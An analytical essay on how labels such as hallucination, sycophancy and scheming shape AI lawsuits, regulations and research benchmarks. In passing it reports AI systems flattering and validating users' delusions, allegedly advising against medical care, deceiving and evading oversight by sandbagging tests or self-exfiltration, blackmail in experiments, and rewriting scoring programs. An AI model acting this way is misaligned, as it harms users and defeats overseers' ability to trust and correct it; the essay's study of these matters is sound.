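### Air Canada's chatbot

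Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the chatbot also linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

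Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal member, Rivers (2024), took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own ...", and called it "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers's own summary, since Air Canada never explained its argument. Still, this is the closest any company in these cases came to blaming its own machine. Rivers dismissed the idea in a single paragraph, writing that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

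Moffatt won under the established doctrine of negligent misrepresentation. It applies when a business that owes someone a duty of care carelessly tells them something untrue or misleading, and they reasonably rely on it and lose money. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt this duty because it was selling Moffatt a service, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found it reasonable to trust the chatbot, because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

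It is unclear whether the chatbot hallucinated. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it 19 days before ChatGPT's launch. An employee might have typed the wrong policy into it. The cause of the error would not matter under Rivers's reasoning, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

By the same reasoning, the pharmacy whose chatbot invents a dose would have a hard time blaming the developer's model. But this was a small claim, and the airline did not produce the contract it was relying on. Rivers also did not have to decide whether a warning beside the chat window would protect a company.

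### Walters and the value of a warning

A warning did help OpenAI in a defamation case in Georgia. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT correctly summarised the parts of the complaint he pasted in, but when he gave it a link, it responded that it could not read documents online. After he tried several more times, it produced a false summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl knew within an hour and a half that this was untrue. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

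According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, Cason gave three reasons for her ruling, one of which was that the output did not count as a statement of fact. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Cason therefore asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not access the internet and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. OpenAI's terms of use warned of inaccurate answers. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave what the ruling calls "flat-out fictional responses".

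Her second reason was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He had to show at least carelessness and, as a public figure, also "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it was probably spreading falsehoods. He presented no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done. OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company had "gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination". Cason also counted the warnings as evidence that OpenAI had been careful.

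Finally, Walters had admitted that the output did him no harm, which would have defeated his claim even if OpenAI had never warned anyone.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it invented things. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability, not negligence. Telling users about the problem helped OpenAI's defence on both what a reader would believe and whether the company had been careful, although its knowledge of the problem could otherwise have counted against it.

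OpenAI warns in its terms, as quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, that output "may not always be accurate". It did not need the word "hallucination" to give that warning, and "errors" would presumably have worked just as well. The label may still help OpenAI indirectly, because far more people have heard that chatbots hallucinate than have read its terms, and a judge could consider that when deciding what a reasonable user knows.

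AEI thinks the ruling gives companies a reason to be open about their products' faults. Walters saw it differently. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes him comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" and then repeats the rumour. The comparison is good because people often believe gossip that comes with a disclaimer. But Riehl did not believe the claim about Walters, and Walters could not identify any other reader.

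OpenAI's warnings, like a gossip's, go to the listener and not to the person being discussed. Someone who has never used ChatGPT hasn't agreed to its terms and can't check what it says about them. If Riehl had believed the accusation and published it, the warnings would have been much less comfort to Walters.

Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, writes that if such disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, suits of this kind are pointless. But he thinks Walters's case was too weak to draw many lessons from. He also notes that OpenAI more or less sets its industry's standard of care, so the company will probably always meet that standard. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, asks whether courts will give warnings the same weight as people come to trust chatbots more. In its 2023 report on GPT-4,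 OpenAI had raised a similar concern about growing trust.

Before relying on these grounds, OpenAI had tried to blame the user. Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reports its early argument that Riehl had misused ChatGPT despite repeated warnings, and that ChatGPT was a tool, not a publisher. Cason refused to dismiss the case at that stage, in a one-page order that explained little. Air Canada tried to avoid liability in the opposite way, by treating its chatbot like a member of staff. Critics of humanlike language usually recommend a description closer to OpenAI's, but companies can use that description in their defence too.

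### Hallucinations that the user "induced"

Google has used the label more directly in its own defence. In October 2025 Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued it for $15 million over false statements he attributed to its AI tools, including accusations of sexual assault. Google's spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned "hallucinations in Bard that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. In court, Google blamed Starbuck himself, citing his "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations", as quoted by Dataconomy.

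That could be a good defence if it is true, because someone who deliberately coaxes a chatbot into insulting them has a weak complaint. Google also pointed out that Starbuck had not given the exact prompts or named anyone whom the output misled. But Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case in July 2026, though she did not find that Google had defamed anyone. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she thought the case might eventually raise new questions about AI, but that this stage depended on ordinary defamation precedents.

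Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this as a theory for proving actual malice. Adams called the claim "sensational" but, before seeing evidence, would not rule out that the AI "can review and understand its own programming". If chatbots can generate false biographical facts, they can surely generate false claims about their own design, as Grok did when it generated a statement about repairs that xAI had never mentioned. Treating a chatbot as a witness with inside knowledge is a serious mistake about how it works, but in this case the mistake would hurt the developer, which is the reverse of the usual worry about humanlike language.

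Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes for its search results. The court's reason was that the claims were Google's own words, which is close to what Rivers said about Air Canada's website. Google is contesting the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

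### Sycophancy as a design defect

Families have also sued over deaths that they link to chatbots, including in *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and more suits followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Its announcement opens by objecting that "OpenAI is allowed to talk to children", which describes the company as the speaker and doesn't mention the chatbot.

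Another suit resembles the example of the pharmacy and the made-up dose. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that ChatGPT was "effectively practicing medicine without a license". They describe the chatbot as if it were a doctor so that its developer will have to pay.

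These are all allegations, as are the claims about sycophancy. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed by an anonymous plaintiff, shows how lawyers turn that label into a legal claim. Its first numbered paragraph begins, "OpenAI designed GPT-4o to never say no", and alleges that the model validated whatever delusion users presented. A journalist might have called this behaviour sycophantic, but the complaint describes it as something OpenAI chose.

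The complaint then makes several claims, including negligence, defective design and failure to warn. To prove negligence, the plaintiff must show that OpenAI was careless. In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the product is too dangerous even when it works exactly as its maker intended, and under strict liability the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. Cason would not apply strict liability to OpenAI because Georgia's defamation law requires fault. A court could apply strict liability under product liability law if it accepts that a chatbot is a product.

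George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides, explains that calling a chatbot a product would bring in a well-developed body of law that some people consider "highly punitive". Courts have sometimes awarded extra damages to punish a defendant that knew its product was dangerous and failed to warn users. If chatbots were treated as products, plaintiffs could also make more use of Hicks and colleagues' point that a chatbot is working as designed when it says something false, because a design-defect claim challenges the design itself.

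The warnings that helped OpenAI against Walters may help it less here, because they warned Riehl that ChatGPT could get facts wrong. A user with delusions needs a warning that the chatbot may agree with a claim because the user made it, not because it is true. Public knowledge of sycophancy could also hurt OpenAI, because plaintiffs would probably want to show a jury what the company admitted after the GPT-4o update.

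The misuse defence is also harder to apply when someone asks a chatbot about symptoms. Google says Starbuck set out to produce false statements, but asking about symptoms is an ordinary use. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly misdiagnosed a man called Scott and persuaded him that seeking medical care was unnecessary and might even kill him. It also alleges that OpenAI had told the public the model had safeguards to recognise people in medical crises. If that is true, OpenAI expected such people to use ChatGPT and could not easily call their use misuse.

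State governments have added a claim about motive. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, announced suits against OpenAI. The main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also cite some models' sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to keep them engaged and dependent.

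The states allege that the agreeableness was deliberate, but OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes an accident. Germani and Spitale distinguished between these two kinds. The model's behaviour would look the same either way, so the states would need other evidence of intent, such as internal messages about engagement. A design-defect claim avoids this problem because a product can be dangerous whatever its maker intended.

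The states also complain about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against the user's wishes, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. "Rogue" suggests an agent that has escaped its maker's control, but the states use the word in a case against the maker.

California has combined many of the private suits in one coordinated proceeding, and Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law expects its latest suits to join. Florida sued OpenAI in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims separately. They could disagree about whether a chatbot is a product, and therefore about whether a plaintiff has to prove that OpenAI was careless.

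## The labels in laws, standards and regulators' letters

Judges in the best-known AI cases had little occasion to write a label into the law, because they applied rules much older than chatbots. Legislators and regulators choose their own words, so if labels distort policy, their writing should show it. The operative text of the main European and American rules shows little sign of this. It rarely uses any of the four labels and covers the same behaviour under other names, such as "inaccurate" data or "deception". The labels turn up more often in letters and guidance, which can put pressure on a company but create no new duties.

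### A label in quotation marks

A voluntary code for AI developers in the European Union comes closest to putting one of the labels into operative text. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, whose abilities could cause large-scale harm ("systemic risk"). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how these developers can show that they are meeting those duties. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to a "small number of providers". A company that signs the code accepts a long series of commitments beginning "Signatories will".

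Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, and the code lists features of a model that might cause them. One such feature is a "tendency to 'hallucinate', to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information". The drafters put "hallucinate" in quotation marks and did not define it. They did the same with "colluding" and "power-seeking", although "power-seeking" appears without quotation marks a page later.

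Li, Yi and Chen (2025) complain in *Beyond Accuracy* that the code leaves hallucination out of its systemic risks. Hallucination is not one of the four compulsory risks, but the code does list it as a possible source of risk, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. A developer can't skip loss of control, but it can consider its model's hallucinations, decide that they do not amount to a systemic risk, and do nothing further about them under the code.

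Neither "scheming" nor "reward hacking" appears in the code. Instead of "scheming", it uses "deception", defined as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". The definition includes evading oversight, for example by detecting a test and deliberately doing badly on it. In ordinary English, deceiving people requires an intention to mislead them. The quoted part of the definition doesn't, so a regulator could apply it without deciding whether a model has intentions. That may make it too broad, since a chatbot that told every user the same popular myth would count as deceiving them.

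The rule that comes closest to covering reward hacking requires signatories to make sure their test results are accurate and free from methodological flaws. If a model rewrote the program that scored it, the company would have to treat the test as faulty, whether or not anyone called the model's behavior cheating.

Elsewhere the drafters describe models in human terms. They define "insider threats" to include "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems", and their examples include both disgruntled employees and a model that copies itself out of the company. They also list "lawlessness", meaning a model's disregard for the law that would bind a person in its position.

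The code gives every duty to the company, even though this is the kind of language that critics expect to excuse developers. If a model copies its own parameters to an outside server, the company must report a breach that serious within five days of learning that the model was involved. It must eventually explain the root cause, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed, so "the model escaped" would not be enough. It must also make particular executives responsible for managing such risks. The drafters reassure companies that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

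### Accuracy law and an invented murderer

Data-protection law covers hallucinations about people without using the word. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, companies must keep personal data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct mistakes. The regulation began to apply in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's launch.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and number of sons. noyb (2025), a privacy group in Vienna, complained to Norway's data-protection authority on his behalf. The group asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine.

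In the complaint, noyb used "hallucination" once, while describing the facts. The legal argument is entirely about accuracy and would be the same without the label. noyb also put "AI hallucinations" in the headline of its press release, and the label drew attention to the case.

In Georgia, Judge Cason counted OpenAI's warnings as evidence of care, but noyb treats the company's statement that output "may not always be accurate" as an admission that the model cannot comply with the law. That goes too far, because a company can take every reasonable step and still make mistakes. But noyb's argument shows that a warning helps a company much less when the legal test is whether data are accurate than when it is what a reader would believe.

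OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that adding web search had since improved the chatbot's accuracy, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. noyb accepted that search might make a repeat less likely, but the old conversation still existed.

The complaint has moved slowly. noyb argued that Norway should handle it because OpenAI's Dublin office existed mainly to give the company "protection by inaction" from Ireland's regulator, but by 30 June 2025 the Irish regulator was in charge of it. noyb still listed the case as pending ten months after filing. An earlier complaint, from April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth, which OpenAI had told noyb it could not correct. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed this complaint as pending after 19 months. The Cross-Border Data Forum recounts that the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik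 complained in Poland about invented biographical details in 2023, when several European authorities opened investigations in quick succession.

Li and colleagues point out that the right to have data corrected assumes that somebody can find the wrong entry and change it. ChatGPT may have had no stored record of the crimes it falsely attributed to Holmen, because it can generate a falsehood afresh from patterns in its training data. Correcting that data would not solve the problem either, since Kalai and colleagues' proof applies even when every birthday in the training text is correct.

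Li and colleagues mainly object that European law relies too much on accuracy. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which people check a model less as it becomes more accurate, so the remaining errors do more damage. They also point out that an answer can mislead without being false. For example, a chatbot that calls a hopeless business plan exciting has made no factual claim that a regulator could correct. The AI Act prohibits some manipulation, but Li and colleagues think its thresholds for harm and purpose are too high to cover ordinary flattery.

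This is a good argument about sycophancy. It is less persuasive about hallucination, because Li and colleagues stretch that word to include sycophancy, oversimplification, false impressions of consensus and even deliberately poor answers to badly written questions. Accuracy is bound to look too narrow as a remedy for all of these, but it is a good standard for Holmen's complaint.

The AI Act's own accuracy rule, Article 15, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" only for systems in listed high-risk areas. Li and colleagues say that this leaves out many important uses, including advice on health questions, so the rule probably would not cover the pharmacy chatbot that invents a dose. They also say it does not cover the evaluation of CVs, but this is wrong, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications and evaluates candidates.

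### American statutes and Chinese rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. One kind is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Another is a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The statute does not use the word "scheming" for this second kind, though many researchers would.

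The statute also excludes much of what researchers have reported under that name. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. This rules out the blackmail experiment and those in which Apollo Research gave models a goal and a reason to hide it. Summerfield and colleagues had complained that such experiments provide little evidence of what models ordinarily do. California's legislators made much the same distinction without taking a position on the word.

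The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used even plainer wording. Its definition of a "safety incident" included a frontier model autonomously engaging in behaviour that no user had requested, in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm. That could describe either a scheming model or an erratic one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

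Laws on companion chatbots treat emotional harm in a similar way. California's SB 243, also from 2025, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features". Operators must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. If they know a user is a child, they must also regularly remind the child that the chatbot is a machine. The statute, which does not mention sycophancy, uses "anthropomorphic" to describe the product's behavior and regulates the company that offers it.

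In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for interactive services described in the title as "anthropomorphic." The draft told providers not to design services with the goal of replacing human contact, controlling users' psychology or encouraging dependence. Services would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The two-hour rule is easy to check without a theory of what the chatbot is trying to do.

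### NIST and "confabulation"

Unlike the EU's drafters, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) replaced the label "hallucination" with "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) includes a voluntary guide to generative AI that lists 12 risks. The second is confabulation, the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The guide mentions "hallucinations" and "fabrications" only as colloquial names for it.

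NIST does not directly say why it chose "confabulation". It comes closest in a footnote, where it reports that "some commenters" think the colloquial names, "hallucination" and "fabrication", attribute human characteristics to machines, which is itself a risk. NIST does not explain why "confabulation", a word for something that patients do, would avoid this problem.

The new word, "confabulation", made little difference to what NIST asked for, and the definition would work just as well for "hallucination". Only the guide's explanation bears on responsibility. It calls confabulations "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", which directs attention to the design, although "natural" could also make the errors sound unavoidable. NIST then says that the risk arises when users believe the false content, and gives the example of doctors who make a wrong diagnosis because a model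 garbled a patient's records.

Scheming is absent from the guide because NIST included only risks with existing evidence and left out speculative risks from future systems. It published the guide in July 2024, five months before Apollo's paper on scheming.

Other officials also used different words from NIST's. A year later the EU's drafters wrote "hallucinate", and in December 2025 American attorneys general described false answers as "delusional".

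### The attorneys general's letter

On 9 December, 42 Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The signatories represent 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The Pennsylvania Attorney General also counts 42, while the law firm Fox Rothschild refers to 40 states. The addressees include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and makers of companion chatbots. The letter lists Replika separately from Luka, the company that makes it.

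The attorneys general define sycophancy as what happens when a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval", which is close to Cotra's original definition. They add that a model may do this by exploiting quirks in the people who rate its answers, and list "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Those words come from OpenAI's post about the GPT-4o update, which the letter cites. The officials therefore accused the industry using a definition taken partly from a company's account of its own mistake.

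The term "delusional output" covers anything "either false or likely to mislead the user", including a chatbot's claims to be human. Taken literally, it includes a wrong date of birth. The attorneys general are mainly concerned with more serious cases. They link chatbots to suicides, a murder-suicide, poisonings and hospital stays for psychosis, and quote messages such as "They are killing me, it hurts". But because the term covers minor errors as well as these cases, it gives companies little help in deciding what to fix first.

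The attorneys general base their legal argument on the idea of a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates people, such as a subscription that is easy to start and very hard to cancel. They say sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns because they "subvert or impair people's autonomy". State laws already prohibit unfair and deceptive business practices, so a company that lets its chatbot produce such outputs may be breaking them. In the letter, the attorneys general also mention duties to warn users and to avoid selling defective products. They add that some conversations could be crimes, since encouraging somebody to commit a violent act is illegal in many states.

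A company that uses a dark pattern, such as a hidden cancel button, normally does so on purpose, but the attorneys general accept that giving too much weight to users' ratings can make a model sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". They might reply that a user whose autonomy suffers is no better off because the company meant well. Even so, "dark pattern" suggests a scheme by the company, and the cause they describe is carelessness.

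They leave no doubt about who has to act. The letter asks the companies to confirm by 16 January 2026 that they will make 16 changes, including these:

- test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before releasing them
- recall products if they cannot control dangerous outputs
- keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue
- make named executives responsible, and link their performance reviews to safety
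- allow outside audits and tell users who have seen potentially harmful outputs

The attorneys general's demand for a permanent warning on the screen where users type could help the companies in court, since OpenAI's warnings were part of its successful defence against Walters. Fox Rothschild advises that businesses using somebody else's chatbot may also be liable for what it tells customers.

Several signatories, including Florida, Iowa and West Virginia, have since sued OpenAI. Arizona has also sued but had not signed the letter. The main charge in the eight states' October suits concerns unfounded claims of safety and does not depend on the label "sycophantic".

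### Brookings and the operational verb

*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, warns against the style the attorneys general used. It argues that human-like terms in policy shift perceived agency away from developers and deployers. If a law uses the phrase "AI makes a decision", readers may overlook the people who chose the data, set the threshold and decided to act on the result. Brookings wants statutes to use verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "rank", to keep "decide" for people and institutions, and to name the company responsible. Instead of writing that "AI verifies identity", an official would write that a particular contractor uses a face-matching program from a particular developer.

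Avoiding human terms for AI and naming who is responsible are separate recommendations, and the second matters more. A rule can use the name of a human vice and still make clear who has a duty, as in "The developer must test its model for sycophancy". "The system shall rank applicants by score" uses an approved verb but gives nobody a duty. Many sentences in the letter describe bots grooming, threatening and encouraging, but every demand is addressed to a company. Brookings notes that many state laws already specify who must test, disclose and monitor, and it expects better wording to help only "at the margin".

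The commentary's evidence that human-like features increase trust is mostly about product design, such as realistic voices and named personas. It supports regulating that design, as California and New York have begun to do. It doesn't show that a legislator's choice of verb affects who is held responsible for a failure, and experiments on wording have so far found little effect on how much people blame companies.

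Brookings makes a stronger point about testing when it observes that an instruction to build a system that can "see an apple" is much less useful than one that specifies the image conditions and the acceptable error rate. The attorneys general make this mistake when they demand tests for sycophancy without saying what would count as failing one. They could have asked each company to measure how often its model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and to publish the rate. Sharma and colleagues had already shown how to run such a test in a 2023 paper, which the letter cites.

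California's AB 316, another law from 2025, deals more directly with the fear that companies will blame their machines. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would have failed under this rule. The law does not restrict how people describe AI.

### Did the labels or the incidents come first?

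A label that was in use before a rule was written may have influenced the rule, but officials may also have been reacting to the incidents that made the label popular. One way to separate these influences is to ask whether the incidents alone are enough to explain the rule.

| Text | Its word for the failure | What came first | Would the incidents alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| noyb's complaint | Inaccurate personal data | The accuracy rule, by years | Yes |
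| NIST's guide | Confabulation | "Hallucination" | Yes for the guidance, no for the choice of word |
| EU code | "Hallucinate"; deception | Both "hallucination" and "scheming" | Only in part, because much of the evidence of deception came from experiments |
| SB 53 | Deceptive techniques | "Scheming" | Only in part, for the same reason |
| Attorneys general's letter | Sycophancy | The label, though some of the deaths came before it was widely known | Yes for a letter, probably not for this one |

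Research on scheming had the most opportunity to influence policy, because the EU's drafters and California's legislators had few serious cases of deception by models outside the laboratory to draw on when they wrote their rules. They probably relied on the research, and therefore indirectly on how researchers had described it. But people had worried about losing control of machines long before anybody used "scheming" for AI, and both groups wrote definitions that do not depend on the word. Even if the label alarmed them, it is hard to find a duty in either text that they would have left out if researchers had used a milder word.

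The letter is the most likely case of a label changing what officials asked for. Deaths and hospital stays would have led to some kind of letter anyway, and many of the same attorneys general had already written to AI companies in August 2025. But the varied harms they list include sexual conversations with children and advice to stop taking medicine, and "sycophancy" is not an obvious name for either. The label came with the explanation that developers had rewarded approval, and the attorneys general built many of their demands around that explanation.

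The attorneys general want companies to categorise complaints about sycophancy and publish summary statistics. If companies comply, the figures will include a user's complaint that a chatbot flattered him, but not one from the pharmacy customer who took a made-up dose, unless somebody classifies the chatbot's answer as sycophantic.

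## The labels in research papers, benchmarks and funding

Even researchers who have studied sycophancy for years disagree about which behaviour to count, and research on hallucination has the same problem. This disagreement matters outside universities because companies quote benchmark scores, and officials cite papers, as if each word always meant the same thing. There is good evidence that the labels have muddled the measurement of AI failures, but much weaker evidence that they changed which failures researchers chose to study. Chatbots were spreading and failing in public during the same years, which could also explain those choices.

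### Papers that measure hallucination without defining it

Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024), in *Confidently Nonsensical?*, searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on computers and human language. They found 103 papers, released up to March 2024, that were substantially about hallucination. Only 44 of these defined the term, while 87 measured hallucination, so at least 43 measured it without defining it.

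The definitions that did appear combined several features, such as whether the output contradicts its source, adds to it, sounds confident or is false. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted 31 combinations. Suppose a news story reports that a minister has resigned, and a program's summary correctly adds that she had held the post for three years. The addition is a hallucination if the word means "not supported by the source", but not if it means "false".

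The measurements varied just as much. Researchers used 25 statistical metrics and 18 specially built datasets or models. Many of the metrics score a text by how far it departs from a reference text, so they can penalise an accurate paraphrase. Some of this variety is harmless, since people who work on translation and people who work on image captions have different problems and probably know what they mean. It becomes a problem when somebody compares hallucination rates from different fields.

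The same team surveyed 171 people recruited through universities and its own social networks, about three-quarters of them academics. More than 92% considered hallucination a weakness of language models. About 54% either preferred the word "hallucination" or had no alternative, and the published figure does not separate the two groups. About 40% of the rest, or fewer than one in five of all respondents, preferred "fabrication". One academic liked "fabrication" because "hallucination" makes AI sound human. Another chose "confabulation" because "fabrication" sounds intentional.

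### Human-like wording in abstracts

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured human-like wording in general, not the four labels. They adapted AnthroScore, a measure that hides the name of a system in a sentence and uses a language model called RoBERTa to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. For a system $x$ in a sentence $s$, the score is

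$$A(s_x) = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}.$$

Hiding the system in the invented sentence "The model struggles to count letters" leaves "___ struggles to count letters". If RoBERTa gives "he" a probability of 0.20, "she" 0.10 and "it" 0.15, the score is $\ln(0.30/0.15) \approx 0.69$. Any score above zero counts as human-like. For "The model occupies 40 gigabytes", the probabilities might be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.40, which gives a score of about −3.0.

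Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as human-like if at least one of its sentences scored above zero on this measure. They analyzed 158,847 abstracts of computer science papers that mentioned a "system", "network" or "model". The share counted as human-like rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In the ACL Anthology, the share had already grown from 5% to 11% between 2007 and 2022.

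The yes-or-no version is easy to understand, but it depends on how often an abstract mentions a model. If each sentence about a model had a 7% chance of scoring above zero, an abstract with six of them would count about 35% of the time and one with seven about 40% of the time. Most of a six-point rise could therefore come from one extra sentence about a model per abstract, with no change in how researchers write each sentence.

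The measure is also of little use for studying the labels themselves. "Hallucination rates fell by half" contains a disputed label but doesn't mention a system to hide, so it gets no score. An abstract that counts as human-like may not discuss failure or blame at all.

Among papers on language technology, those on interpretability (how models work inside), ethics and dialogue systems were the most likely to describe AI in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng argue that human analogies make other approaches easy to overlook. One of their examples is the habit of testing models with exams written for people. They do not want researchers to give up the analogies, which they credit with useful ideas, including asking a model to reason step by step.

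### Experts who agree that sycophancy is a problem

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers published from 2023 to 2026 and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. They also broadly agreed that a model is sycophantic if it sides with a user's mistaken claim or gives the user a lot of unearned praise. They disagreed about whether a model is sycophantic if it softens its criticism or keeps quiet about a weakness to spare the user's feelings.

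The review sorted the papers by what the model was responding to and how openly it did so. A paper could fall into more than one group.

| How the model behaves | User's factual claims | User's opinions | User's abilities or character | User's emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly agrees, praises or validates | 44 papers | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Does so through tone, framing or omission | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

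Of the 70 papers on sycophancy, 44 dealt with models that give up or contradict a correct answer to suit the user, and only 12 with open praise of the user. This suggests that the word's ordinary meaning, flattery, did not steer the research. The likely reason is that it is much easier to check whether a model dropped a right answer than whether its praise was excessive. The counts are only a rough guide, because Ye and colleagues were looking for different kinds of behaviour and did not try to collect every paper.

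More recent work follows the everyday meaning of "sycophancy" more closely. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found few theoretical accounts of sycophancy, so it drew on five online dictionaries and Cotra's description of Sycophants to write questions for people to rate a chatbot's behaviour. *BASIL* (2025) starts from the psychology of ingratiation, which includes flattery, conforming to somebody's opinions and changing how one presents oneself. These are the clearest cases of a label's everyday meaning shaping what researchers measure. The resulting measures are arguably an improvement on tests of factual answers, which would have missed much of what users disliked about the GPT-4o update.

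Benchmarks with "sycophancy" in their names no longer all measure the same thing. *SycEval*, by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, compared three models, partly by disputing their answers, and found Gemini the most sycophantic. ELEPHANT ("Evaluation of LLMs as Excessive SycoPHANTs") tests whether a model protects the user's self-image, for instance by accepting a one-sided account of a quarrel. Gemini was the least sycophantic model on that test, which covers 10,404 queries and 11 models, according to *PARROT* (2025), another sycophancy benchmark. SYCON Bench measures how quickly a model changes its position when a user keeps pushing, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

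The two Gemini results need not conflict, because a model may give way easily on facts and still offer little comfort. But a company could truthfully advertise whichever result it preferred. Ye and colleagues give a similar example from OpenAI, which reported in August 2025 that it had made changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, though the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Both findings could be correct, and a regulator who asked only whether OpenAI had "reduced sycophancy" would learn little from the answer.

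*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none of the studies it reviewed tested whether people perceived the behaviour as sycophantic. One common method is to ask the model "Are you sure?" and count how often it abandons a correct answer, but a model could also do this because it is easily confused. *BASIL* points out that a user's objection may contain real evidence, in which case changing the answer is reasonable.

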